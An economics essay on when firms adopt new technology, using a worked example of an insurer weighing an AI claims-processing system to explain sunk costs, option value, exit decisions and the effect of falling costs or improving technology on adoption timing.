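# Adopt now or defer: fixed costs and the timing of technology adoption, with enterprise AI as the case

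## What a firm pays to change over to a new technology

Technology adoption is a firm's decision to start using a technology in its operations, rather than just try it out. Economists study it together with diffusion, the spread of a technology across firms, because diffusion is the sum of individual firms' adoptions over time. Hall and Khan (2003) observed in *Adoption of New Technology* that the benefits of a new technology usually arrive over its working life, while the firm bears most of the costs at the start and cannot recover them. They concluded that the firm is choosing between adopting now and deferring. The strength of that conclusion depends on what the firm pays, when it pays, and how much it could recover.

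### The costs of an AI claims system

An insurance company might consider an AI system for its claims department. At present, its staff read each claim, check it against the policy, ask for missing papers and decide on payment. The new system would read the claim, propose a decision and pass doubtful cases to a person. The company would pay some costs once, at the changeover, and others for as long as the system runs.

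| Item | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Cleaning old claim files, merging duplicate forms | Keeping new records in order |
| Integration | Connecting the system to policy and payment software | Maintenance |
| Process | Deciding which claims go to a person, rewriting procedures | Staff time on those claims |
| Training | Teaching handlers and supervisors the new routine | Teaching new recruits |
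| Testing and controls | Trials on past claims, audit logs, a route for appeals | Monitoring and spot checks |
| Access to the AI model | Security review and contract | Usage fees and seats (a price per user) |

Hall and Khan, writing with factory equipment in mind, list new machines, employee training, complementary equipment and the output a firm loses if it shuts down for installation. In an AI project, data and process work take much of the place of the machines. For *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) interviewed managers about 51 deployments and asked what had been hardest to fix. In 77% of cases, they named change management, data quality or process redesign. That figure does not show what share of the budget went on these problems.

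One case resembles claims handling. A logistics company received more than 100,000 repair invoices a year, some by fax and some by telephone, and employed seven people to process them. Before the AI could work, the company had to cut thousands of redundant invoice templates down to hundreds. Its experts then checked thousands of the AI's outputs and explained every mistake, on top of their normal jobs. Very little of this work would appear on the software supplier's invoice. The system went live in eight weeks, and processing the repair invoices now takes two people.

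Other costs go uncounted. In the same sample, 61% of the successful projects followed at least one failed attempt, and firms seldom charge the cost of the failure to the project that eventually worked. Pereira and colleagues also studied only successes, so their figures leave out companies that paid these costs and got nothing.

### Flow benefit and net present value

The flow benefit, written b, is the extra profit per year that a technology brings once it is in use, net of running costs. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) has a simple way of working out the saving on a single task. A person takes one hour at wage w. The AI-assisted method needs some amount of computing, which costs m, plus v hours of human review and correction for each acceptable result. The firm gives the task to AI when

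m + wv ≤ w.

Firms can easily overlook the time their staff spend checking a system's answers. If a task takes an hour by hand and checking the system's answer takes 50 minutes, the system saves at most ten minutes per task, however cheap the computing is.

Suppose the insurer handles 100,000 claims a year at a staff cost of $20 each. With the AI system, each claim costs $10 in staff time and $1 in usage fees, which saves $9 a claim, or $900,000 a year. Maintenance, monitoring and seats cost $300,000 a year, which leaves a flow benefit of $600,000 a year. Suppose also that the one-time work of changing over costs $2 million. This is the fixed cost of adjustment, K, which does not depend on how much the firm then uses the technology.

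If the system lasts five years, it brings in $3 million for an outlay of $2 million. But the benefits arrive after the outlay, and later money is worth less because the insurer could have earned a return on it in the meantime. Discounting adjusts for this. At a yearly interest rate r, a dollar due in one year is worth 1/(1 + r) today, and a dollar due in two years is worth 1/(1 + r)². With r at 10%, the five yearly benefits are worth about $545,000, $496,000, $451,000, $410,000 and $373,000, for a total of roughly $2.27 million. Subtracting the outlay, K, gives the net present value, which is the value today of all future benefits minus costs. It is about $270,000, compared with $1 million before discounting. If the system lasted only four years, the project would lose money. If the yearly benefit, b, continued forever, the net present value would be b/r − K, or $4 million.

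If the number of claims halves, the saving falls to $450,000 and the flow benefit to $150,000, but K stays at $2 million. Over five years the insurer loses about $1.4 million, even though the same AI still beats a person on each claim. *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a workshop report from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the example of a bank that must fine-tune a chatbot (train an existing model further) on its private data. If few customers use the chatbot, the bank may sensibly keep its human agents. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* leaves integration costs out of its basic comparison, which takes established workflows as given, but notes that a firm facing these costs needs discounted savings large enough to cover them.

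### Fixed costs and sunk costs

A fixed cost does not vary with the firm's output or its use of the technology, while a sunk cost is one the firm cannot recover. People often use the two terms interchangeably, and the literature is inconsistent about what "fixed cost" means. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, uses "fixed cost" only for ongoing expenses, such as head-office salaries, that end when the firm shuts down. Hall and Khan use it for the up-front costs of adoption. K is fixed in Hall and Khan's sense, but that does not determine how much of it is sunk.

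An example from Pindyck shows why recovery matters. A company is considering entering a market for two years. It would earn about 11 in the first year and either nothing or about 44 in the second, with even odds, so its expected earnings are 33, assuming a zero interest rate for simplicity. If entry requires a single sunk payment, the company will pay up to 33, which is less than 17 a year. If entry instead requires a yearly payment that stops when the company closes, it will pay up to 22 a year, because in the bad case it can leave and skip the second payment. The insurer can likewise stop paying usage fees if it abandons the technology, but it can't recover the money it spends on rewriting procedures.

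Accounting can make a sunk cost look like a fixed cost. A firm may spread the cost of a system over five years in its books, where it appears as a yearly charge alongside salaries, but cancelling the system in year two does not recover the cost assigned to the remaining three years. Pindyck says it is incorrect to treat such charges as fixed costs.

When a firm can resell its equipment, only part of the purchase price is sunk. Suppose the insurer buys its own servers for $500,000 and could sell them a year later for $200,000. The whole purchase is a fixed cost, but only $300,000 of it is sunk. Pindyck gives two reasons why resale prices tend to be low. The first is that buyers of used machines cannot tell good ones from bad, so they offer a price based on average quality. Owners of better machines then keep them, which lowers the average further. He includes office equipment and computers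 among his examples. The second reason applies to equipment that only one industry can use. A steel company can sell its mill to another steel company, but it will want to sell when steel prices are low, which is when the mill is worth little to anyone. The insurer cannot resell its staff's retraining or its redesigned procedures.

### One large change or many small ones

Adjustment costs are the costs a firm incurs when it changes how much it uses of an input, such as labour or machinery. *Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand* (Hamermesh and Pfann, 1996) surveys the shapes these costs can take, and two of them lead to opposite advice.

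Lumpy costs are the same for a small change as for a large one. Hamermesh and Pfann give the example of an economics department that has to place the advertisement, book the interview rooms and sort the applications whether it wants to hire one new professor or six. Convex costs rise more than proportionally with the size of the change. The usual formula is ½c(ΔX)², where ΔX is the change made in one period and c sets the scale, so a change twice as large costs four times as much.

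Suppose the insurer has 100 claims handlers to move to the new system. If each round costs a lump sum of $200,000, moving everyone at once costs $200,000 and moving them in ten monthly groups costs $2 million. If the cost is convex, with c at $100, moving everyone at once costs $500,000 and moving them in ten groups of ten costs $50,000 in total. A firm with lumpy costs therefore does nothing for long stretches and then makes one big change, while a firm with convex costs moves a little at a time.

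For decades economists mostly assumed the convex shape. Hamermesh and Pfann trace the habit to a 1960 study of a paint manufacturer, which used a smooth curve as a "suitable first approximation" to the costs of hiring and layoffs. Later writers kept the curve, which made the algebra manageable, but forgot that it was only a first approximation. Data on individual plants have since given lumpy costs a good deal of support. *Adjustment Costs, Learning-by-Doing, and Technology Adoption under Uncertainty* (Pavlova, 2001) cites studies in which plants invest in bursts separated by long periods of inaction. But lumpy costs are probably only part of the explanation. *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs* (Cooper and Haltiwanger, 2006) fits a model to plant-level data and finds that a mixture of convex and lumpy costs matches best.

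The insurer too seems to face a mixture of fixed costs and costs that rise with the speed of change. It connects the AI system to its payment software once, whether for ten users or a thousand, but retraining the whole department in a single week would stop claims processing. Figures for a whole industry cannot show which kind of cost dominates because, as Hamermesh and Pfann point out, the total can look smooth even if some firms make large changes each year while the rest make none.

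### Lost output and lost expertise

Part of the cost of changing over is lost output rather than a payment. Experienced claims handlers settle fewer claims while they teach their colleagues the new system, but the firm's accounts show only a slow quarter. Hamermesh and Pfann say this is probably why there are so few direct measurements of adjustment costs.

In Pavlova's model, a firm's output depends on the quality of its technology, a, multiplied by its expertise with that technology, h, which lies between 0 and 1 and grows with use. When the firm adopts a better technology, it loses a fixed percentage of its expertise, plus an amount that increases with the size of the improvement. In an invented example, a firm with a = 1 and h = 0.8 produces 0.8. It adopts a technology that is 40% better, and its expertise drops to 0.44. Output falls by nearly a quarter, to 1.4 × 0.44, or about 0.62.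 The firm produces as much as before once its expertise recovers to about 0.57, and output can then rise towards 1.4. Pavlova cites plant studies in which productivity drops after a burst of investment, then gradually climbs past its old level.

The best date for a firm to adopt a new technology can depend on whether adoption requires money or only a loss of expertise. In the version of Pavlova's model where the firm only loses expertise, a boom does not change the date, because it multiplies all of the firm's output and so raises the gain from better technology and the loss from relearning by the same factor. When adoption also requires a payment, the firm adopts sooner in booms and later in recessions, because the payment is smaller relative to its revenue in a boom and larger in a recession.

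### Costs that return with each upgrade

In Pavlova's model, the firm spends money and loses expertise each time it adopts a new technology. This matters a great deal for AI, which changes fast, because a cost is one-time only if the work is still usable after the next upgrade. If the insurer had to repeat its $2 million of work every three years, it would gain about $1.5 million in discounted benefits each time, and the project would never break even.

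Much of what a firm spends on one technology may remain useful when it adopts another. One technology company in Pereira and colleagues' sample built an AI assistant for its sales staff in months because it had already developed a platform for customer support. The company could not recover the money it had spent on that platform, but the platform remained useful. In 42% of the deployments, the firm could have swapped one AI model for another freely. Evidence from the market for models is less clear. MIT FutureTech describes data from OpenRouter, a service on which changing models is very easy, and many users there stay with older models after newer ones appear. Testing a replacement may be expensive, or users may have built their software around one model's habits. They may also just prefer the old model, in which case the data are weak evidence about switching costs.

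### Subscriptions and rented computers

A technology sold by monthly subscription can still have a fixed cost. Suppose the insurer buys 200 seats of an AI writing assistant at $30 a month each, or $72,000 a year, and can cancel at any time. It also takes each of the 200 employees off work for two days of training, at $300 a day. The training costs $120,000, more than the first year's fees, and cancelling the subscription recovers none of it, so the adoption is only partly reversible. If the insurer skips the training, it still bears a cost, because its staff then learn by making mistakes on real letters.

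Cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power over the internet, removes a large purchase that firms once could not avoid. Rebekah Dix and co-authors, who study this change, presented at the MIT workshop. A bank with its own machines has to guess how many customers will use its chatbot, and if it guesses too low, the service performs poorly. A bank that rents can adjust capacity as demand changes, which turns a fixed cost into a variable one. It still has to fine-tune the model before serving its first customer. Older firms also have to move their old software to the cloud, and VoxEU's *Cloud computing and firm growth* gives this as a reason established companies have gained less from the cloud than young ones.

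Firms also pay for inefficient use while they learn a new technology. *Firm Productivity and Learning with Digital Technologies* measures how efficiently nearly 100,000 firms use the cloud computing they rent, based on records of their processor use. Their efficiency improved by 33% in the first year after adoption and stabilised only after four years. Until then, they were paying for computing that a more experienced firm would not have needed, and this waste looks like an ordinary running cost on the bill.

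## The argument that firms decide when, not whether

Hall and Khan make their case about timing in one paragraph near the start of a survey article for the *New Economy Handbook*. The article has no equations or new data, and mostly reviews other economists' studies of why some technologies spread faster than others. Others developed the formal models of the decision. Citations often misspell Beethika Khan's surname as "Kahn".

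### Three premises

Hall and Khan assume that adoption brings benefits each year and has up-front costs that the firm cannot recover, above all the cost of learning. Some technologies also carry a continuing fee, but they expect it to be much smaller than the initial cost. They also assume that a firm that declines today can reconsider later. They don't state this assumption at first, but later list "the opportunity to delay" among the features that adoption shares with other investments.

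If the insurer turns down the AI claims system in January, it can reconsider in February, when it may know more and the system may be better. Adopting, by contrast, commits it to spending $2 million. The date would matter much less if the insurer could return the system at any time for a full refund. It could then adopt as soon as the system earned more than $200,000 a year, the interest on $2 million at 10%, and return it if things went badly.

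### Why adopters rarely go back

Hall and Khan's first conclusion is that adoption is usually an absorbing state, meaning that firms rarely abandon a technology once they have adopted it. This is because keeping a technology is much easier to justify than adopting it.

The insurer needs a flow benefit of at least $528,000 a year to earn back $2 million over five years at 10% interest. Once it has paid, it cannot recover the money by going back to the old procedure, so it does better to keep the system as long as the flow benefit is above zero. If the benefit is between zero and $528,000, the insurer would keep a system it already had but would not adopt a new one. A 12% fall from the expected $600,000 is enough to make the insurer regret the purchase, but it would not drop the system unless the benefit fell by 100%.

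Hall and Khan say only that firms rarely abandon a new technology for an old one, so an insurer that replaces its AI system with a better one still fits their argument. The argument also depends on the flow benefit staying positive, which running costs can prevent. If the insurer handles fewer than about 33,000 claims a year, its savings of $9 a claim don't cover the system's $300,000 of yearly upkeep, and the sunk $2 million is not in itself a reason to keep the system.

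### Why a firm may defer a technology that would pay

The second conclusion is that uncertainty about the benefits gives waiting an option value, which is the value of being able to decide later, when the firm will know more. An insurer that waits can still adopt if it hears good news, but one that adopts can't recover its $2 million if it then hears bad news. The insurer should therefore adopt now only if it expects to do better than break even.

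Hall and Khan compare the firm's position to holding a call option, a contract that gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price. The owner may do better to wait than to buy as soon as the share price passes the set price. Similarly, they argue, a firm should adopt when the benefits are "somewhat above costs" rather than just equal to them. They take the idea from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book on investment, and credit Paul Stoneman and other economists with applying it to new technology.

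Older accounts of diffusion do not allow for a firm that chooses when to adopt. Hall and Khan describe two. In the learning or epidemic model, potential users may all value a technology equally and face the same price, but they hear about it from their neighbours at different times, and each adopts after hearing. In the heterogeneity model, everyone may know about the technology, but some value it more than others, and each adopts once its valuation exceeds the cost. Either model can produce the S-shaped curve that diffusion usually follows, so the curve alone cannot show which is right.

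The option account adds a third kind of firm, one that has heard of the technology and expects to gain from it but still waits. Advertising speeds adoption if firms are late because they have not heard of the technology, but it does nothing for a manager who already knows about it and is waiting to see whether demand holds up. That manager might respond to a long contract from a customer, or to a supplier who offers to share any loss. Hall and Khan present waiting as a reason for slow diffusion alongside the other two. An industry probably contains all three kinds of firm.

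### The studies Hall and Khan reviewed

Two of the studies concern cash machines in US banks between 1971 and 1979. Timothy Hannan and John McDowell (1984) found that adoption depended on a bank's size, the concentration of its market, whether it belonged to a holding company, and local wages. High wages made adoption more likely, which fits the idea of a flow benefit, since a cash machine saves more where tellers cost more. Garth Saloner and Andrea Shepard (1995) estimated how likely a bank without cash machines was to install them in a given year. Banks with more branches and larger deposits adopted them sooner. Saloner and Shepard read this as evidence of network effects, meaning that customers value a bank's machines more when they can find them in more places. Hall and Khan add that a bank with more customers can spread the fixed cost further.

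Saloner and Shepard's method suits the question of when banks adopt ATMs, because it treats a bank without them as one that has not yet decided. But the study covers only first installations, so it cannot show whether banks later removed their ATMs.

Susan Helper (1995) surveyed US makers of car parts about computer-controlled machine tools. She compared the effects of the expected saving, the supplier's market share and the length of its contracts with customers. Among suppliers that stood to gain a lot in efficiency but had no stable customers, fewer than half adopted the tools. The option account predicts this for a firm with sunk costs and uncertain demand. But the same result would be expected if suppliers without contracts forecast fewer sales, so it does not show whether they were waiting or had concluded that the tools would be unprofitable.

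Thomas Hubbard (1998) studied two kinds of on-board computer in trucking. A trip recorder logs the truck's speed and idle time, and the firm reads the log when the truck returns to base. The more elaborate system also transmits the truck's location and lets the driver and dispatcher talk. Firms with stable customer relationships benefited more from trip recorders, which help them monitor drivers, while firms that found loads on the open market were more likely to adopt the more elaborate system, which helps with dispatch. Hubbard's results explain which firms benefit from each device but provide little evidence about delay.

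Only Adela Luque's 1998 thesis directly addresses the second conclusion. She used the option approach to study the adoption of robots and computer-aided design and manufacturing in US plants, and found that her proxies for uncertainty helped predict which plants adopted. Hall and Khan report neither the direction nor the size of the effect, so their summary gives the option account only modest support. They cite no study for the first conclusion, which they call a "stylized fact", economists' term for a broad regularity taken as given.

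### Firms that never adopt

Some firms never adopt. An insurer with 10,000 claims a year would save $90,000 with the AI system but pay $300,000 to run it, so it should decline even if someone else paid the whole cost of switching. An insurer with 80,000 claims would have a flow benefit of $420,000, which is less than the $528,000 it needs to justify adopting. It might adopt if the system became cheaper or better, but otherwise it never will.

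Whether to adopt is still a real question for any firm whose benefit never reaches the adoption hurdle, the level at which adopting now becomes better than waiting. A defender of the framing could reply that such a firm has deferred every year, but then no observation could count against the claim that firms choose only when to adopt. That reply also erases a useful distinction between the insurer with 80,000 claims, which a modest discount might win over, and the one with 10,000, which needs a different product.

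Hall and Khan ask what determines the ceiling on diffusion and when it would be below 100% of potential users, though the factors they review mostly concern speed. A study they cite, by Laurence Baker (2001), is relevant to both the ceiling and the speed. It found that hospitals were less likely to adopt MRI scanners where health maintenance organisations, insurers that watch closely for costly procedures, had a larger share of the market. A scanner brings in less money where insurers restrict its use, and for some hospitals it may never bring in enough to cover its cost.

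Current figures on AI do not separate firms that are waiting to adopt it from firms that have no use for it. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a US Census Bureau survey to estimate that about 18% of American businesses were using AI in April 2026 and that about 22% would be by autumn. Use was highest in information, finance and professional services, and lower in manufacturing, retail and wholesale. Firms' stated plans have been a fair guide to use in the near future. The Federal Reserve (2026) noted that around 9% of firms said at the start of 2025 that they planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June was in line with that. But a firm with no plans for the next six months would give the same answer whether it was waiting for better software or had no use for the software at all.

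### Chances that expire

The premise that a firm can decide again tomorrow is false when an offer has a deadline. If a car maker will buy only from suppliers that have computer-controlled tools by June, a supplier without them must adopt them by then or lose the order. For that order, the old question of whether the benefits exceed the costs is the right one, because the supplier can't adopt later and still get the order.

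More often the firm can still adopt later, but at a higher cost. Suppose the insurer is replacing its payment software this year and can connect the AI system for a total cost of $2 million while the engineers are there. Next year the same job would cost $2.5 million. The discounted benefits are about $2.27 million, so the project would gain $270,000 this year but lose $230,000 next year. The insurer can still defer, but unless the benefits grow or the cost falls, deferring this year amounts to deciding not to adopt.

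Building a new plant is one such moment. Hall and Khan describe work by Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian on American paper mills between 1972 and 1990, which found that new plants under stricter environmental rules were more likely to use cleaner production methods. A company can choose its process freely when it builds a mill, but changing it later may mean tearing out working equipment. Regulation can also take the decision away from the firm by requiring or prohibiting a technology.

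### Abandoned AI projects

If adoption is an absorbing state, reports of companies giving up on AI seem to count against the argument. Two such reports appeared in November 2026, Hale's *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data* (2026) and Bacudo's *Most firms ditch agentic AI projects over unclear value* (2026). Both draw on SnapLogic's press release of 17 November, *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026). Agentic AI means systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and SnapLogic sells software that connects such systems to a company's data. For the survey behind the release, the research company 3GEM questioned 1,000 IT decision-makers in Britain, the United States and Germany between 21 July and 4 August.

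The 54% is the share of respondents whose companies had abandoned agentic AI projects because the business value was unclear. As Bacudo reports it, the figure does not distinguish a three-week trial from a system that had been handling orders for a year, or show how many projects each company kept. In the same survey, 85% of respondents were confident that they could scale up their use of AI, which is hard to reconcile with a general return to older methods.

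An earlier figure, also widely repeated, covers only pilots, the limited and cheap trials that build knowledge and leave the full decision open. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The survey, which ran in October and November 2024 with 1,006 respondents, asked what percentage of AI projects at the proof-of-concept stage, where a firm tests whether an idea works, the organisation had abandoned before production. The figure therefore excludes working systems that companies later switched off. Some coverage, such as CIO Dive (2025), reported the 42% without mentioning that it applied only to proof-of-concept projects.

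A firm that ends a pilot has deferred adoption, or perhaps learned that the benefit will never reach the hurdle. It has not left the absorbing state, because it had not yet adopted. The S&P Global survey also found that, among organisations investing in AI, the share with generative AI in use rose from 41% to 60% over the same year. Firms were dropping more pilots while also putting more systems into use, as one would expect if they were simply trying more projects.

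There is less evidence on working systems. *AI Rollback* (2026) reports research by the company CambrianEdge.ai in which 18% of organisations had "abandoned or rolled back" AI initiatives after quality failures and other difficulties. Rolling back sounds more like giving up a system in use, but the figure combines the two, so at most 18% of those organisations did that. One fall in the official statistics may also reflect firms giving up AI. According to Notebookcheck, the Census survey showed AI use among firms with more than 250 employees falling from 13.5% in June 2025 to 12% in August. That is a net change, so it does not show which firms stopped. The survey covers use in the previous two weeks, so a company that used AI only occasionally could also drop out of the count without having decided to stop.

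Many projects are neither in full use nor abandoned. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026), a podcast on S&P Global's next survey, describes a "clogged project pipeline" in which many initiatives remain in limited deployment. None of these surveys properly tests the absorbing-state claim, which would require checking whether firms that had a system in full operation still used it a year or two later.

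Hall and Khan assume that continuing fees are small compared with the initial cost. That may not be true of AI agents, which is one good reason to expect more exits from AI than from machine tools. In the SnapLogic survey, 64% of respondents reported moderate or significant overspending on agents, and only 42% said they could accurately forecast their future AI spending, including charges for tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers bill. If the fees exceed the savings, the flow benefit is negative, and a firm may want to stop using AI however much it spent on the changeover.

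### Why sunk costs can matter when a firm considers quitting

The usual advice to a manager in that position is to ignore the money already spent, because no decision can recover it. Hall and Khan likewise say that fixed costs are irrelevant after adoption. O'Brien and Folta (2009), in *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit*, agree that the money is gone but point out that a firm that leaves and later wants to return must pay again. The original entry cost therefore still matters because it suggests how much returning would cost.

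Suppose the insurer's claims have dropped and its AI system now loses $200,000 a year. In a year, the insurer will learn whether business has recovered. There is a 25% chance that it has, and the system would then earn $600,000 a year for the following four years. Otherwise, the losses will continue. Ignoring interest, running the system for all five years whatever happens would lose an average of $200,000 in total, which seems to be a clear case for quitting.

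But the insurer can keep the system for one year and then switch it off if the news is bad. It then risks $200,000 for one chance in four of earning $2.4 million, which is worth $400,000 on average. If it quits now and would have to pay the full $2 million again to restart, it has one chance in four of making $400,000, which is worth only $100,000. Keeping the system is therefore better, even at a loss. If restarting were free, quitting now would be better, because it would be worth $600,000. The two options are equal when restarting costs $800,000. The original $2 million matters here only as a guide to what a restart might cost. A restart would probably cost less, since some of the work, such as cleaning old claim files, might still be usable.

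O'Brien and Folta tested the idea on 16,447 listed American firms in 405 industries between 1985 and 2003. They measured uncertainty by the volatility of share prices in the industry. Because sunk costs are hard to observe, they inferred them from research spending, which creates knowledge that a firm can rarely sell, and from how closely the business was related to the firm's other activities. On average, a firm had a 2.4% chance each year of leaving a given industry. Where sunk costs were high, exit was about 93% less likely under very high uncertainty than under very low uncertainty. Where sunk costs were low, more uncertainty made exit slightly more likely.

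That difference is O'Brien and Folta's best argument against the view that firms stay put because managers cannot admit mistakes. A manager looking for excuses could point to an uncertain future whether or not sunk costs were high, yet uncertainty kept firms from leaving only when returning would be expensive. The evidence is indirect, however. Heavy research spending may also reflect managers' commitment to an industry for other reasons, although O'Brien and Folta took steps to account for this. They also studied firms leaving whole industries, whereas an insurer can drop its AI system and go on selling insurance.

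The same reasoning shows when a firm should leave quickly. Intel, which had built its business on memory chips, left the main market for them in 1985, although the future of that market was very uncertain. O'Brien and Folta explain that Intel could move its manufacturing resources and research skills into microprocessors, so it gave up little by leaving. The benefit of staying can never exceed the cost of coming back. Half of the respondents in the SnapLogic survey felt pressure to keep investing in AI agents even when the business case was hard to prove. Continuing to invest may be sound for a system that took years to build into a company's work, with better information due soon, but O'Brien and Folta's argument does not support it for a pilot that the company could restart next month at little cost.

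## Waiting for a cost that is known to fall

In Hall and Khan's account, a firm facing uncertainty has a reason to defer because it may learn something by waiting. But a firm can also gain by waiting when it has nothing to learn. If it knows that a technology will be cheaper or better next year, it may do best to delay a project that is already profitable, and it can calculate how long to wait.

### The rule for a falling cost

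Suppose the insurer's AI system would bring in $300,000 a year indefinitely. Changing over costs $2 million today, but the cost is falling as suppliers write ready-made connections to common payment software. In units of $10,000, b is 30 and K is 200. The interest rate r is 10%.

If the insurer waits a little longer, it gives up b for that time. In return, it earns interest of rK on the money it has not yet spent, and it pays a lower price when it does adopt. It should wait as long as these two gains together exceed b, and adopt when

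b = rK + the yearly fall in K.

Calculus gives the same rule. A firm that adopts at date T pays K(T) and receives benefits worth b/r at that date. The value today is e^(−rT) × (b/r − K(T)), where e^(−rT) discounts for T years at a continuously compounded interest rate r. Setting the slope of this expression with respect to T to zero gives the equation above. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, derives the rule in a model he built with Olsen in 1984, in which buyers have full information, machines last forever and nobody can resell them. The right-hand side of the equation is also the yearly rent a leasing company would have to charge to cover the interest on its money and the machine's loss of value.

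Now suppose K falls continuously at 20% a year. At today's cost, waiting saves the insurer interest at a rate of 20 a year while the price falls at a rate of 40 a year, so the insurer gains 60 a year by waiting and loses 30. The gain equals the loss when 0.1K + 0.2K = 30, or K = 100. This is half of today's cost, which K reaches in about 3.5 years.

| Adoption date | Cost at that date | Value today |
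|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 100 |
| 2 years | 134 | 136 |
| 3.5 years | 100 | 141 |
| 5 years | 74 | 137 |
| 10 years | 27 | 100 |

Adopting now has a net present value of $1 million, so the project passes the usual test. Waiting 3.5 years raises that to about $1.41 million. The insurer can get most of this gain without a very precise forecast, because adopting a year early or late costs it only about $20,000. But waiting ten years is no better than adopting now.

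Karshenas and Stoneman, in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, distinguish two conditions for adoption. The profitability condition requires the benefits to exceed the cost, and the arbitrage condition requires that the firm could not do better by waiting. Profitability determines which firms eventually adopt, and arbitrage determines when. The two conditions give the same date only if firms ignore future changes.

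The rule needs a small adjustment for a system with a limited life. In the earlier example, the insurer's system earned $600,000 a year for five years and had a net present value of about $270,000. If the five years start whenever the insurer adopts, and it buys only one system, then waiting a year postpones the whole $270,000 but doesn't forfeit a year's benefit. At 10% interest, that costs $27,000. Because delaying a project that barely breaks even costs so little, the insurer should wait if it expects the $2 million cost to fall by even 1.5% next year.

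### What buyers expect

In a 1976 paper, which he republished as *On technological expectations* (1983), Nathan Rosenberg argued that expected improvements were an important and neglected influence on when firms adopt. A manager who expects a better machine soon may have good reason to decline a profitable one, though the decision may look irrational to someone who assumes that the machine will stay as it is.

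Foreseeing a fall in price can delay adoption by years. In the example, a shortsighted insurer would adopt as soon as b exceeded rK, so it would adopt today, because 30 is more than 20. An insurer that foresaw the price fall would wait 3.5 years. A smaller company with a benefit of 10 would adopt after 3.5 years if it were shortsighted and after nine if it foresaw the fall. The delay is the same 5.5 years for every such company whose shortsighted adoption date has not already passed.

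Ireland and Stoneman (1986), in *Technological Diffusion, Expectations and Welfare*, modelled how different ways of forming expectations affect how widely and when a technology is used. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, cites them for the result that buyers may delay when they expect the supplier's production costs to fall. There is some evidence that buyers think this way. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, tested a model of firms that expect the best current technology to improve, and found support for Rosenberg's argument.

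If governments pay suppliers to innovate faster, firms may put off buying today's equipment because they expect it to become obsolete. In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, David lists this among several ways in which policies to encourage innovation can slow adoption. He also argues that a long delay does not by itself show that managers are ill-informed or set in their ways, since each firm has a best waiting time.

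Costs do not always fall by themselves. Suppliers often learn to make equipment more cheaply by making more of it, so the price may not fall if every buyer waits. In David and Olsen's model, adoption may never begin for this reason, even though it would continue unaided once enough firms had bought. The simple rule takes the path of K as given, which is reasonable for one insurer among thousands but not for the whole industry.

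### When the technology improves instead

Suppose K stays at 200 but the technology improves, so that the yearly benefit on offer grows at a rate g of 5%. The best date to adopt then depends on how the improvement affects firms that have already adopted.

In some cases, every user receives the improvement. For example, a software supplier might update all its customers' systems at no extra charge. If the insurer waits, it loses today's benefit and saves the interest on K, but it will have the same system in later years either way. So it should adopt once b reaches rK, which is 20, however fast the technology is improving. With a benefit of 30, it should adopt now.

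The insurer should not adopt much earlier than that, even though the project would be profitable. A benefit that starts at $100,000 a year and grows by 5% a year forever is worth $100,000/(0.10 − 0.05) = $2 million, which just covers the cost. But in the early years, the system would earn less than the $200,000 a year in interest the insurer could earn by keeping its money. If the insurer waits about 14 years for the benefit to reach $200,000 a year, the project is worth $500,000 today, net of its cost, instead of nothing.

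In other cases, the adopter is stuck with the version it installed. Waiting then has an additional advantage, because the firm will get a better version and keep it for ever. Over a year, the benefit on offer grows by gb, and an increase of that size is worth gb/r if it lasts for ever. The firm should adopt when

b = rK + gb/r, which rearranges to b = rK × r/(r − g).

With r at 10% and g at 5%, the hurdle doubles from 20 to 40. The insurer's benefit is only 30, so it should now wait almost six years. Waiting is worth about 112, compared with 100 for adopting today.

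The basic oxygen furnace is closer to this case than to the software supplier's. It was a major advance in steelmaking and dates from 1949, but according to Hoppe the first large American producer did not adopt it until 1964. By 1980 it accounted for 80% of American steel capacity. She reports Ulrich Doraszelski's suggestion that firms waited until engineers had improved the furnace enough, although the arrival of improvements is also uncertain in his model.

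Treating an improvement as a price cut can give the wrong adoption date for a firm that needs only one system. Economists often do this because a machine that does more for the same money is like the old machine at a lower price, a comparison David makes in his essay on policy. If the insurer treated the 5% improvement as a 5% fall in K, its hurdle would be 0.1 × 200 + 0.05 × 200 = 30, and it would adopt today. The correct hurdle is 40, because a firm that waits gets a larger benefit, not just the same benefit for less.

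Many systems will fall between these two cases. Upgrade capture, written s here, is the share of later improvement that an installed system gets without the firm paying the fixed cost again. The hurdle is then

b = rK × (r − sg)/(r − g).

This is rK if s is 1 and the doubled hurdle if s is 0. If the insurer captures half of the improvement, its hurdle is 30, which puts it exactly at the threshold for adopting.

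### The case for waiting for ever

In the formula for the firm that is stuck with its version, the hurdle rises without limit as g approaches r. With r at 10%, the hurdle is five times rK when g is 8% and ten times rK when g is 9%. If g equals or exceeds r, no benefit is high enough.

If g = r = 10% and the benefit starts at 30, adopting today is worth 100. In present value, adopting in ten years is worth 226, and adopting in 20 years is worth 273. The value approaches 300 without reaching it, so the insurer can always do better by choosing a later date. If g is above r, the value grows without limit. Yet an insurer that always chose the later date would never adopt, and would get nothing.

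The trouble comes mainly from assuming that the firm can adopt only once. Suppose the insurer plans to wait 20 years. It could instead adopt today, use the system for 20 years and then buy the new version as planned. The first system would cost 200 and bring in about 259 in today's money, leaving the insurer about 59 better off. With these numbers, a system pays for itself in 11 years, so any plan to do nothing for longer than that is a mistake.

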